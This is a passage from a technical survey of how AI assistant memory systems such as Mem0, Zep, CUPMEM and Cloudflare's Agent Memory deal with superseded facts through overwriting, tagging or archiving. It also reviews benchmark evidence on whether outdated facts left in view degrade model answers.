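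Zep's name matching also favors mistakes that people can undo. According to Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, the system errs toward keeping "Sarah" and "Sarah Brown" as separate people because a wrong merge is hard to reverse.

Graphiti has performed poorly in an outside test. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran it on 385 cases designed to make memory systems fail at forgetting. It passed 24% of the cases that depended on a time qualifier, its best result in any category it could attempt. It passed 13% of those in which the new information used different words from the old, and one of 40 in which a single statement combined several facts. The dates account for only part of these failures. Accurate dates can't correct a fact that the model extracted badly, and Graphiti's search returns facts that a model has reworded, whereas many of the cases check for the original wording.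 A system that stored the raw text scored between 82% and 100% in most categories.

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* lists two other systems: MemStrata, which uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement to decide which memories replace others, and A-TMA, which labels each memory as current, historical or part of a transition.

### Mem0's change of design

Mem0's 2025 design let a language model overwrite and delete memories, but the company dropped both operations in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the step that compared new facts with old ones was slow and destroyed context. Overwriting sometimes erased important details of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information that users needed later.

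The new system makes a single call to a language model, which extracts facts from the conversation and adds each one as a separate record. Mem0 reports that this cuts extraction time from about two seconds to one and produces better memories, because the model can focus on the new material. The company also values the history itself, giving the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. An assistant needs a record of both cities to tell that "your old neighborhood" means New York.

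Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the new system, says that with the change, "nothing is overwritten or deleted". This describes the automatic process. Developers can still delete memories or set expiry dates, and the guide suggests doing so if the growing number of memories becomes a problem. A copy of the guide from November 2026 describes the same design.

Mem0 handles outdated facts more loosely than Graphiti, which closes an old fact's valid interval when a new fact arrives. Mem0 relies on search to rank current information above outdated information. Mara's store would hold separate memories for Boston, Austin and Dallas, and a question about her home should bring up Dallas first. But nothing would mark Austin as a city where she never lived unless the text of the Dallas memory mentioned the mistake.

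### What the benchmark scores measure

Mem0 supports the change with scores on public benchmarks, and two of these bear on superseded beliefs. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. In the smaller of its two standard versions, a history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The relevant facts come up in passing, so a user who has bought a car might ask for help with insurance without announcing the purchase. Knowledge-update questions test whether the assistant has noticed that something about the user has changed. Temporal-reasoning questions require it to work with dates the user mentioned or with session timestamps.

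Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, introduced the other benchmark, BEAM. It has 100 generated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens each, with 2,000 questions that test ten abilities. For a knowledge-update question, a language model picks a fact and its later revision from the conversation's plan, and a human reviewer checks the result. Event-ordering questions require the assistant to give the sequence in which information developed. Contradiction-resolution questions test whether it notices and reconciles inconsistent statements far apart in the conversation. A language model grades each answer against a list of required points and can give half marks for a point.

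| Type of question | Mem0's old design | Mem0's 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, knowledge update | 79.5 | 93.6 |
| LongMemEval, temporal reasoning | 51.1 | 97.0 |
| LongMemEval, something the assistant said in one session | 46.4 | 98.2 |
| BEAM at 1 million tokens, knowledge update | Not reported | 65.0 |
| BEAM at 1 million tokens, event ordering | Not reported | 53.6 |
| BEAM at 1 million tokens, contradiction resolution | Not reported | 35.7 |

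The gains on LongMemEval are large, but they can't all be attributed to retention. In the same release, Mem0 changed how it extracts facts, began linking memories that mention the same person or thing, and added keyword and entity matching to a search that had relied on similarity of meaning alone. It also began storing what the assistant says, which the old design often left out. The largest gain in the table, almost 52 points, is on questions about something the assistant said in a single session, which don't depend on superseded beliefs. To measure the effect of retention, someone would have to run the new system with and without deletion, changing nothing else.

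The knowledge-update score is also weaker evidence for keeping old beliefs than its name suggests, because a store that holds only the latest value can answer a question that asks for the latest value. Niksarli and Baheti tried ten of LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions on their own store, once searching only current versions and once searching the whole history by date. Both searches found the answer to eight. Keeping old beliefs can help more with temporal reasoning, where an answer may depend on when something used to be true. Mem0's score in that category rose by 46 points.

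Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence against overwriting when they tested ChatGPT's memory in August 2024. Human testers held short series of three to six chats with it, then asked 97 of the benchmark's questions. The GPT-4o version answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model could read the chats in full. ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the conversation went on. The test covered one product more than two years ago and doesn't separate overwriting from other failures, but it shows the kind of loss that Mem0 later reported in its own system.

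Contradiction resolution is the new design's weakest category on BEAM at 1 million tokens, and its score at 10 million tokens is 32.5. One plausible reason is that the design can keep two conflicting statements without detecting the conflict. Suppose Mara says in January that she has never been to Texas and in March that she grew up in Houston. Neither statement reports a change, so neither supersedes the other. An add-only store keeps both, but it has no tag to mark them as disputed, and a search may return only one of them.

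*Fortunate Recall* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested Mem0 on BEAM. Mem0 answered 34 of 70 knowledge-update questions correctly but only 5 of 70 contradiction questions. The paper's own memory system, which manages different types of memory by different rules, answered 33 update questions and 29 contradiction questions correctly. Its contradiction score fell to 19 when it treated all memories as a single type. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mem0's own, because the paper marked each answer simply right or wrong. But they suggest that what a system does with its old records matters more for contradictions than for ordinary updates.

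### Reading the dates

This approach works only if whatever reads the store takes the dates into account. That could be the search that selects entries, the language model that turns them into an answer, or both.

Searches do not always use the dates they have. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for building a graph with dates and then ignoring time when it retrieves facts. Graphiti's documentation does describe searches that filter by date, but filtering can also cause problems. Niksarli and Baheti's search of the past first fetches the 100 versions closest in meaning to the question and then discards those with the wrong dates. On eight temporal-reasoning questions, it placed the right answer among its top ten results three times, whereas a search of current versions alone did so five times. Old versions had crowded the initial list, and the search ranked the remaining versions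 by meaning without considering how recent they were. Eight questions are too few to establish a rate, but Niksarli and Baheti propose fixing the problem by ranking the remaining versions again by how close they are to the date in question.

The model needs to see the dates as well. Zep prints a date range after each fact it supplies, with "present" as the end date if the fact is still valid. Mem0 uses time when it ranks memories but doesn't return it as a separate field. A model that reads Mem0's results therefore relies largely on the wording of the memory for dates, as in "User moved to San Francisco in January 2026".

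Models respond to labels that mark a fact as outdated. When *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) removed words such as "outdated" from the old facts in a benchmark, the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems fell by up to 14 points. The paper treats the labels as a flaw in the benchmark because they let systems with no method for handling time pick out the current fact, but that effect is encouraging for designers who want to use status tags.

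Dated records can also be enough to answer questions about the past. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) used 62 pairs of questions, with one question set before a change and the other after it. A model that received the full dated history answered both questions correctly in 59 pairs. When it received only four retrieved records, each with its date, it answered both correctly in all 62.

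Weaker models may benefit less from dates. Rasmussen and colleagues compared Zep's dated facts with the full chat history on LongMemEval. On knowledge-update questions, GPT-4o improved from 78.2% to 83.3% with Zep, but the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that less capable models may need help to understand the dates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dates, because Zep also cut the text from about 115,000 tokens to 1,600. Both models are also from 2024. Even when a model understands the date ranges, an old value may still interfere with its answer, but this needs to be tested.

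Text derived from the store can lose the dates. A summary of Mara written on 10 March would place her in Austin, probably without a date range, and retiring the Austin fact ten days later would not change the summary. Zep deals with this by updating its summaries of people and things as the last step in processing a new message, but such a step cannot change an email the assistant has already sent.

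## The case for archiving old beliefs out of view

Supporters of archiving treat storing a belief and showing it to the model as separate decisions. A company may have good reasons to keep the record that Mara once lived in Boston, but no reason to show it to a model that is addressing her parcel. The system keeps everything, answers questions about the present from current beliefs alone, and opens the archive only when a question concerns the past. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "functional forgetting", meaning that an outdated record may stay in an audit store, but the agent may not use it as a premise.

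For a question about the present, a perfect archive gives the model the same text as perfect deletion would. Tagging leaves outdated beliefs in the text the model reads, which can make its answers worse. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two memories that returned the same top result for all 468 test questions and differed only in how many outdated statements appeared below it. When the results carried no dates, accuracy with the memory that returned more outdated statements was 29.5 points lower for one model and 65.6 points lower for another.

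### How CUPMEM decides what the model may use

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, archives beliefs that have become outdated without anyone saying so. In their main example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. The user says nothing more about cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan their commute around a bike.

The system files beliefs in a fixed set of slots covering ten areas of life, such as health, work and transport. Some slots, including the current way of commuting, normally hold one value, while others can hold several. The news about the leg goes through four steps:

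1. **Extract the change.** A language model picks out the parts of the conversation that bear on the user's present situation. It turns each into a proposed belief with a slot, a confidence score and the supporting text. Here it proposes "broken leg" for a health slot.
2. **Search for beliefs that may fall too.** The system collects old beliefs from the area the news touches, from areas that the change is likely to affect, and, in limited numbers, from everywhere else. An injury can affect transport, so the search finds the bike commute.
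3. **Judge each old belief.** A model chooses between keep, stale, replace and unknown. "Stale" archives the belief, and "replace" archives it in favour of a new value. "Unknown" means that the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing has established a new one. That fits the commute, because the user hasn't said how they will get to work.
4. **Answer from authorised beliefs.** When a question arrives, the system works out what the question takes for granted and checks it against the earlier judgements. If the user asks for a maintenance plan for their daily rides, the system blocks the assumption that they still ride, and the model answers from active beliefs.

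Chao and colleagues had their system judge which beliefs were outdated before a question was asked, because finding the new evidence had not been enough for other systems to answer correctly. LightMem, the best existing memory system in their tests, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed an outdated belief, but still got 99% of those questions wrong.

They tested CUPMEM with GPT-4o mini on STALE, their benchmark of 400 unannounced changes. A direct change concerns the same attribute as the old belief, as when a Seattle resident sets up utilities in Portland. An indirect change concerns a different attribute but still makes the old belief outdated, as the broken leg does.

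| What the question requires | Direct change, model alone | Direct change, with CUPMEM | Indirect change, model alone | Indirect change, with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether the old belief still holds | 30.0% | 91.0% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| Rejecting a request that assumes the old belief | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Applying the new state unprompted | 11.0% | 32.0% | 1.5% | 43.0% |

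Averaged over all six settings, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The weakest results are in the last row. A request such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the system has no false premise to block. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the conversation without any memory system, scored 71% and 55% on these requests, despite a lower overall score of 55.2%. CUPMEM's archive stopped the model from relying on the old belief much more often than it got the model to plan around the new one.

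Part of that weakness probably comes from the model. Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a newer Qwen model on a subset of the indirect changes, adapted so that an agent rejoins a team whose plans have changed. CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall and 75% on applying the new state, using about two million tokens per episode. TRACE, which checks an agent's old memories only when the agent returns to work, used a quarter as many tokens and scored 58.9%.

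CUPMEM has done badly outside everyday conversation. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* compared eight memory systems on four sets of clinical questions, and CUPMEM came last on all four when GPT-5 wrote the answers. One reason may be that its fixed slots allow only one value for "current health state", whereas a hospital patient often has several conditions at once.

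### Conclusions drawn from a fallen belief

CUPMEM uses common sense to predict which other beliefs a change might affect. Wang and colleagues' PACMI, which ranks memories by status, follows recorded links instead. A "supports" link runs from a record to a claim based on it, and a "used by" link runs from a claim to a decision that relied on it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with an assistant that notes that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. The note supports the claim that the hotel suits a user's trip, and the assistant uses that claim when it decides to recommend the hotel. It then learns that the hotel is sold out that night.

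| Record | How the news reaches it | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel X has rooms on 10 January | Directly | Superseded |
| Hotel X suits the trip | Through a "supports" link | Needs verification |
| Recommend Hotel X | Through a "used by" link | Historical only |
| Hotel X serves breakfast | No link | Active |

A language model makes only the first judgement, that the news replaces the note about rooms. The program then follows the links and assigns the other states by rule. The claim that the hotel suits the trip remains usable but ranks lower in searches. The recommendation becomes historical only, because it accurately records what the assistant once advised but should no longer guide action. PACMI leaves the note about breakfast active because no link leads to it. A system that demoted every similar record might lose that note, since it also concerns Hotel X.

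If two chains of links reach the same record, the record takes the more severe state. Unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, PACMI doesn't check whether a claim has other support. If a second note said that the user could travel on 11 January instead, Hotel X might still suit the trip, but PACMI would mark the claim as needing verification. That is a reasonable response to partial evidence, since marking the claim doesn't withdraw it.

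PACMI answered 3 of Wang and colleagues' 300 questions incorrectly. The strongest rival, a version of the memory system A-MEM that links related notes without tracking whether they still hold, answered 29 incorrectly. The whole gap came from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact, and most of it seems to depend on a separate component that checks each question for such assumptions. Without that component, PACMI's errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. When Wang and colleagues instead stopped changes from spreading along the links, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

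The links had little opportunity to help in this test because each case had only six old memories and the system retrieved five entries per question, so the model nearly always saw the news itself. Wang and colleagues supplied the links by annotation and describe extracting them from ordinary text as an unsolved problem. Every linked record in the test needed a new status, so the results can't show how often PACMI would demote a conclusion that still holds.

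PACMI only lowers the rank of old records, so it still retrieves some of them. For questions about the present, 34% of the entries it retrieved were outdated or depended on something outdated.

### Reopening a decision

An archive can keep a replaced value and still lack the information needed to tell when to restore it. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, give the example of a client's budget. The store holds $30,000, a message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the user says the second figure was an error. A store that overwrites has lost the first figure, while a flat archive still has it but doesn't record that $50,000 replaced it. Memory of Memory links each value to the one it replaced, so the program can follow the link back and restore $30,000.

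For each new fact, a language model chooses an operation that relates it to the current value. NOOP records further support without changing anything. The other five do the following:

| Operation | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Mara moves from Boston to Austin | Austin becomes current; Boston becomes superseded |
| Reject | Austin was a mistake, and Mara lives in Dallas | Dallas becomes current; Austin becomes contradicted |
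| Contest | Two colleagues name different cities, and nothing shows who is right | The current value stays, marked as contested, with the other as an alternative |
| Resolve | Mara confirms one of the two cities | That city becomes current; the other becomes contradicted |
| Revoke | A colleague withdraws the latest report | The previous value returns, or the entry becomes empty if there was none |

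The first two operations keep update and revision distinct. "Contest" covers the case where the system has two candidate beliefs and no grounds for choosing between them, which many stores can't represent.

Qin and Lu tested reversals on 140 cases in a simulated household. In these cases, a message withdraws an earlier false report that an object has moved, without repeating the object's original location. Memory of Memory recovered that location every time, and a version that didn't retain old values never did. An ordinary search over all the stored text recovered it in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal came straight after the false report, and in 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came between them. Most of the benefit therefore comes from simply keeping the old text.

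Graphiti, Zep's library, still held the original location in every case but never recovered it, because its automatic process treats a withdrawal as another fact and has no step that reopens a retired fact.

The contested state also helped in a second set of 140 cases, in which two reports disagreed and a later check settled the disagreement. The system flagged every conflict before the check and gave the right location 97.9% of the time afterwards. A model reading the plain stored text noticed 96.4% of the conflicts but gave the right location only 57.1% of the time after the check. It did worse because it had to weigh all three messages again for each question.

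Memory of Memory also performed well when a fact changed repeatedly, giving every object's current location correctly after eight moves. A model that read ten retrieved messages was right 25% of the time, or 64% when the messages were numbered in order of arrival. This favours archiving over showing the model a labelled history. But the model had only four billion parameters, and the messages followed fixed templates.

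The result reversed on natural conversations. Qin and Lu took 78 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval and had the model answer from the stored values alone. It scored 52.6%, compared with 69.2% for a search over the original messages. In one conversation, a user's figure rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in a passing remark about looking forward to owning a home, and the system recorded neither number. Using a larger model to extract facts raised the score to 61.5%. The system also filed the same attribute under different names, so new values often did not replace old ones.

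Hiding entries that only look outdated causes a different problem. A user who mentions one film in March and another in May has watched both, but the second mention can look like a replacement for the first. When Qin and Lu removed the earlier of any two retrieved messages that appeared to conflict, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 15.2% on questions that combine several facts, such as "How many films have I watched?"

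### Cloudflare's version chain

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has built this kind of archive into a commercial service called Agent Memory. Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) announced it as a private beta in April. The service sorts memories into facts, events, instructions and tasks, and gives each fact or instruction a topic key, such as "editor preference".

When a new memory has the same key as an old one, the service marks the old one as superseded and adds a pointer from it to the new one. For Mara, the chain would run from Boston to Austin to Dallas. The service also deletes the old memory's vector, the list of numbers that lets a search find text by meaning. The text of the Boston memory stays in the database, but a search by meaning over the extracted memories no longer finds it. According to Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, events accumulate and do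 not conflict. If the service classes each film a user watches as an event, the films can still be counted.

The service deliberately keeps every original message and searches those too, so Mara's January message about Boston can still turn up despite the archive. Cloudflare gives these matches a low weight and describes them as a safety net for details that extraction missed. The same kind of loss hurt Memory of Memory on natural conversations. Hiding the original messages as well would make Boston less likely to turn up, but the service would then lose any fact it had failed to extract.

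The chain depends on matching keys. If the service files one message under "home city" and another under "current address", both remain current. The chain also can't reverse itself, and Cloudflare's *Agent Memory* documentation lists commands to add, search, inspect and delete memories, but none to reinstate a superseded one. If the move to Dallas turned out to be an error, the application would have to find Austin and store it again. A separate delete command removes a memory and the source messages linked to it.

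### The judge behind the archive

For questions about the present, archiving handles simple changes no better than overwriting does. *TEPA* (2026) tested an archiving system on 300 questions about single facts that later statements directly replaced. The system answered 89.0% correctly, the same as a store that kept only the latest value. A store that added every fact without retiring any scored 58.3%, so the gain came from removing old values from view.

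Both approaches require deciding which beliefs are outdated, which is hard when nobody states that something has changed. The clinical system in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* keeps current information in one store and superseded or resolved information in another. On one benchmark, it identified 53.9% of the cases in which a new record superseded an old one, up from 28.6% for a simpler version. Medical notes are difficult because a new drug may replace an old one or be added to it, and the date alone doesn't show which.

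The search also has to apply the judge's decisions. Murshed found that Graphiti marked superseded facts as invalid when new ones arrived, but that its default search didn't use the marks. Such a store has the records an archive needs but doesn't keep them out of view.

When a system archives a belief that is still true, the mistake is harder to notice. Suppose it reads "Mara finished her penicillin course without problems" and archives her penicillin allergy, but the message was about a different patient. A model asked to suggest an antibiotic then won't see the allergy, just as if the system had deleted it. If the system had tagged the allergy as outdated instead, the entry might still have been in view, and the model or a doctor could have questioned it. Archiving is better than deletion only once someone discovers the mistake and can restore the allergy with its date and source.

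The clinical system reduces this risk in two ways. It decides whether to add old records to the evidence based on how similar the question is to the stored memories, so a question can retrieve them without mentioning the past. It also makes permanent deletion a separate decision and considers it only for records already in the archive, so an error in judging what is current cannot erase a record by itself.

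## Whether old facts in view spoil answers about the present

Deleting and archiving both keep "Boston" from a model addressing Mara's parcel. That precaution is justified only if a model shown both "Boston" and "Dallas" is more likely to send the parcel to Boston than one shown only "Dallas". Psychologists call a similar effect in people proactive interference, where older information disrupts recall of newer information, as when someone with a new phone number gives out the old one.

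Test results from existing memory systems suggest that outdated facts in view do a lot of harm to answers, but they can't establish it. In *Fortunate Recall*, systems passed 75.8% of tests when the search returned no harmful outdated text and 6.0% when it returned some. But a search that returns an outdated fact may also have missed the current one, so the outdated text may not explain the whole gap. A fair test has to show the model the current fact every time and vary only the old material around it.

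### Long streams of overwritten values

Wang and Sun (*Unable to Forget*, 2025) adapted a memory test that psychologists use on people. A model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", then has to give the latest value for every category. The main experiment used 46 categories and gave each one between 3 and 400 values, shuffled so that no category came up twice in a row.

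Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of values doubled, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. This held for models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, though the larger ones declined more slowly. When the stream contained few old values, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. As the number of old values grew, wrong answers came from further back, and at the highest counts models increasingly gave words that had never appeared in the stream.

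Wang and Sun ran another experiment to rule out text length as the cause of the errors. They kept 46 categories with 125 or 350 values each and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two, and less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. The length of the text and the number of old values were the same in both cases, so neither explains the drop on its own. An assistant looking up the address for a parcel needs only one current value, and this model could almost always find two among thousands of entries.

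Old values in a prompt can cause errors even when the question concerns only one variable. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current value of a single variable, and compared prompts containing up to 64 of its old values with equally long prompts containing none. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters made no errors on prompts without old values, but made some when there were 64. In all seven of its errors, GPT-4o gave one of the two most recent old values. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an old value in 331 of its 333 errors.

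Wang and Sun also inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, which is close to what a status tag is meant to do. With 100 values per category, this improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and the wrong answers clustered among the values given just before the instruction. Models with built-in step-by-step reasoning generally did no better than versions without it.

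Wang and Sun got much better results by interrupting the updates with a question about the current values, a made-up answer, and a new request, followed by the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then handled 150 values per category as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without the interruption. Whether a model can ignore old values therefore depends on how the prompt separates them from the new ones. One instruction covering hundreds of entries is also a weaker signal than a date or label on each entry. These experiments ended in May 2025, and the models are now old.

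### The first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested whether long streams simply overload a model, in which case it should lose the first value of a category as easily as the latest. They gave 39 models the same kind of stream, again with 46 categories, and changed only whether the question asked for the first value or the latest.

With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% accuracy on both the first and the latest value. With 300, they gave the right first value about 25% of the time and the right latest value 3% of the time. All 39 models did better on first values. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, in which new material displaces old.

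When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value from the same category 56% of the time, and in most other cases they gave no value. Only 0.2% of errors were values that had never appeared in the stream, far fewer than we would expect from Wang and Sun's account of heavily loaded models. Chattaraj and Raj propose that early entries have an advantage because a language model processes each word using only the words before it, so the earliest entries can affect everything that follows. They did not test this explanation.

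A bias towards first values is the wrong one for an assistant, because most questions concern the present. But the averages hide large differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's accuracy across all stream lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 162.5 | 137.8 |
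| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced, so the bias isn't inevitable in models of this kind. Model size accounted for only 6% of the variation in latest-value scores. o1, a reasoning model, recalled the first value almost perfectly but did badly on the latest.

The individual scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score, but GPT-5 should have scored lower because its accuracy with 300 values was 38%, compared with 100% for o1. The longest streams also contain 13,800 entries, far more than the handful a memory system normally gives a model.

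### One obsolete statement among four

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested prompts of a more realistic size. They took their questions from FactConsolidation, a task in MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests for agents with memory. The task gives a model a numbered list of statements, some of which contradict earlier ones, and asks about the final state. The prompt includes a rule for settling conflicts, "the newer fact has larger serial number" (quoted in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, 2026).

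Memory systems have done badly on this task. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites scores of 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep on questions that need only one fact. These scores don't show whether the search missed the new statement or the model read it and still answered with the old one.

Poikarayil and colleagues ran the test without the search. For each of 74 questions with one old and one new statement, they wrote two prompts of four statements each. The first contained the new statement and three unrelated ones. The second was identical except that the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

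| Model | New statement and three unrelated ones | New statement, old statement and two unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 50 times in total, and each time the wrong answer was the old value. This is the clearest evidence that an obsolete fact does more damage than unrelated text, because the length of the prompt, the new fact and the instructions stayed the same. The prompt also contained everything the models needed to choose correctly.

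However, the old statements in FactConsolidation often match the real world, while the updates are invented. In one question, the list first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true of the play, and later gives Thomas Kyd. The models probably learned about Beaumarchais in training, so the update contradicts what they already know. That knowledge wasn't enough on its own to cause errors, since both models answered every question correctly when the old statement was absent. But it may have made the old statement harder to reject than one about where Mara lives, which a model wouldn't know from training.

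Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. They also tested only two models from one family, on the same 74 questions they had used while developing the prompt.

A separate test varied how much text the search supplied. Raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens, or from about 4 statements to 34, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the new statement was present every time. On questions with a conflict, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. Most of the extra statements were unrelated to the question, so irrelevant text can make a conflict harder to resolve even without adding a contradiction.

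### Dates and labels beside old values

Some of the harm that researchers attribute to old facts comes from leaving out their dates. Murshed's test without dates showed large drops in accuracy when old versions of a fact stayed in view. Murshed then repeated the test with the year beside each statement. The questions were about real changes, such as a footballer's move to another team. Most of the facts had only two or three versions, and the models could answer few of the questions without help (8.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and 24.4% for GLM-4.6).

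| Model | Years shown | Old versions removed | Old versions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 97.2% | 95.7% |

Without years, the model is given two statements that name different teams, with nothing to show which is current. Its errors here are not proactive interference, because a careful human reader would also have to guess. With years, one model lost no accuracy when the old versions were included, and the other lost 1.5 points. This is good evidence that, for short histories with correct dates, tagging old facts can work as well as removing them.

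Guo and colleagues tested labels written in words in 600 dialogues where a user's preference had changed and the old choice came up again shortly before the question. They left this late mention unchanged, marked it "no longer current", or replaced it with neutral text.

| Late mention of the old choice | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: gave an old value | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: gave an old value |
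|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 12.3% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 19.0% |
| Marked as no longer current | 62.5% | 25.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Replaced with neutral text | 62.3% | 17.0% | 95.0% | 2.8% |

The first row exaggerates the weakness, because an unmarked mention can sound as if the user has gone back to the old choice. The other two rows come close to a direct comparison of marking and deletion. Marking the old choice produced about as many correct answers as removing the mention for Qwen2.5-7B, and slightly more for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the model could learn from the label that the old choice had lapsed. The comparison covers only this late mention, though, since the user's original statement of the old choice stayed in every version.

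The position of a labelled value can also affect the answer. When Guo and colleagues moved a labelled old value closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave one in either position.

*Ground Truth First* found that the format of the history also affected accuracy. A model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when it saw superseded facts as separate dated entries, and 79 when it saw the history as prose. The difference is only seven questions, but it suggests that a sentence such as "Mara moved from Boston to Dallas on 1 February" may lead to fewer errors than two separate entries.

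Larger models also seem better at choosing between old and new values. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, stored an old value beside the correct one and tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model. The two smallest followed the old value half the time, while the versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did so 1% of the time or less. However, when a separate source gave the correct value, the larger models often followed an outdated note that carried a newer date. A model that relies on dates can therefore give outdated answers if the system records those dates incorrectly.

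### What goes wrong inside the model

A model that gives an old value may still encode the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the current value from a model's internal state just before it answered. When the models wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on shuffled labels assigned it only 3% to 6%.

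The problem seems to lie in attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier piece of text contributes to its next word. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention that went to old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Guo and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has a score of s, and k old values each have a score of t, the current value's share is:

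e^s / (e^s + k × e^t)

Suppose the current value scores 2 points higher than each old one. It gets 88% of the attention against one old value, 42% against 10, and only 10% against 64, because many low-scoring values can together outweigh one high-scoring value. But if the gap is 10 points, the current value still gets about 99% of the attention against 256 old ones. Under this formula, old values can cause errors, but a model that separates current from old sharply enough can cope with a long history.

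Guo and colleagues confirmed that attention matters by raising the attention scores of current values and lowering those of old ones. This increased Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6% without making any correct answer wrong. A simpler version of the method raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%. The method isn't yet a practical remedy, because it needs a program that can already identify the current value. Such a program could simply insert a statement of that value before the question. Doing so raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy to 98.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only to 65.4%.

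### Changes that nobody announces

In all these tests, the new value appears explicitly in the text. The STALE benchmark, by Chao and colleagues, uses changes that a model has to infer, sometimes from a remote clue. In one case, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot and says the dry heat drove it indoors. Dry heat doesn't fit Portland's climate, so the user has probably moved.

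For each case, a language model wrote an old statement and then a new one that undermined it without openly contradicting it. Human experts reviewed the results. Chao and colleagues placed the two statements in separate conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it about other things. They asked the same three kinds of question as the CUPMEM test: questions about whether the old belief still holds (state resolution), requests that take it for granted (premise resistance), and requests that depend on the change but mention neither the old belief nor the new evidence (implicit policy adaptation).

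In this table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes to a different one:

| Model | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
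| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 2.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, scored 92% on recognizing when a belief about the same attribute had lapsed, but it rejected only 30% of the requests that assumed the belief was still true. Sycophancy may explain some of this gap. Deleting the old belief from memory would not fully solve the problem, because the user's request reintroduces it.

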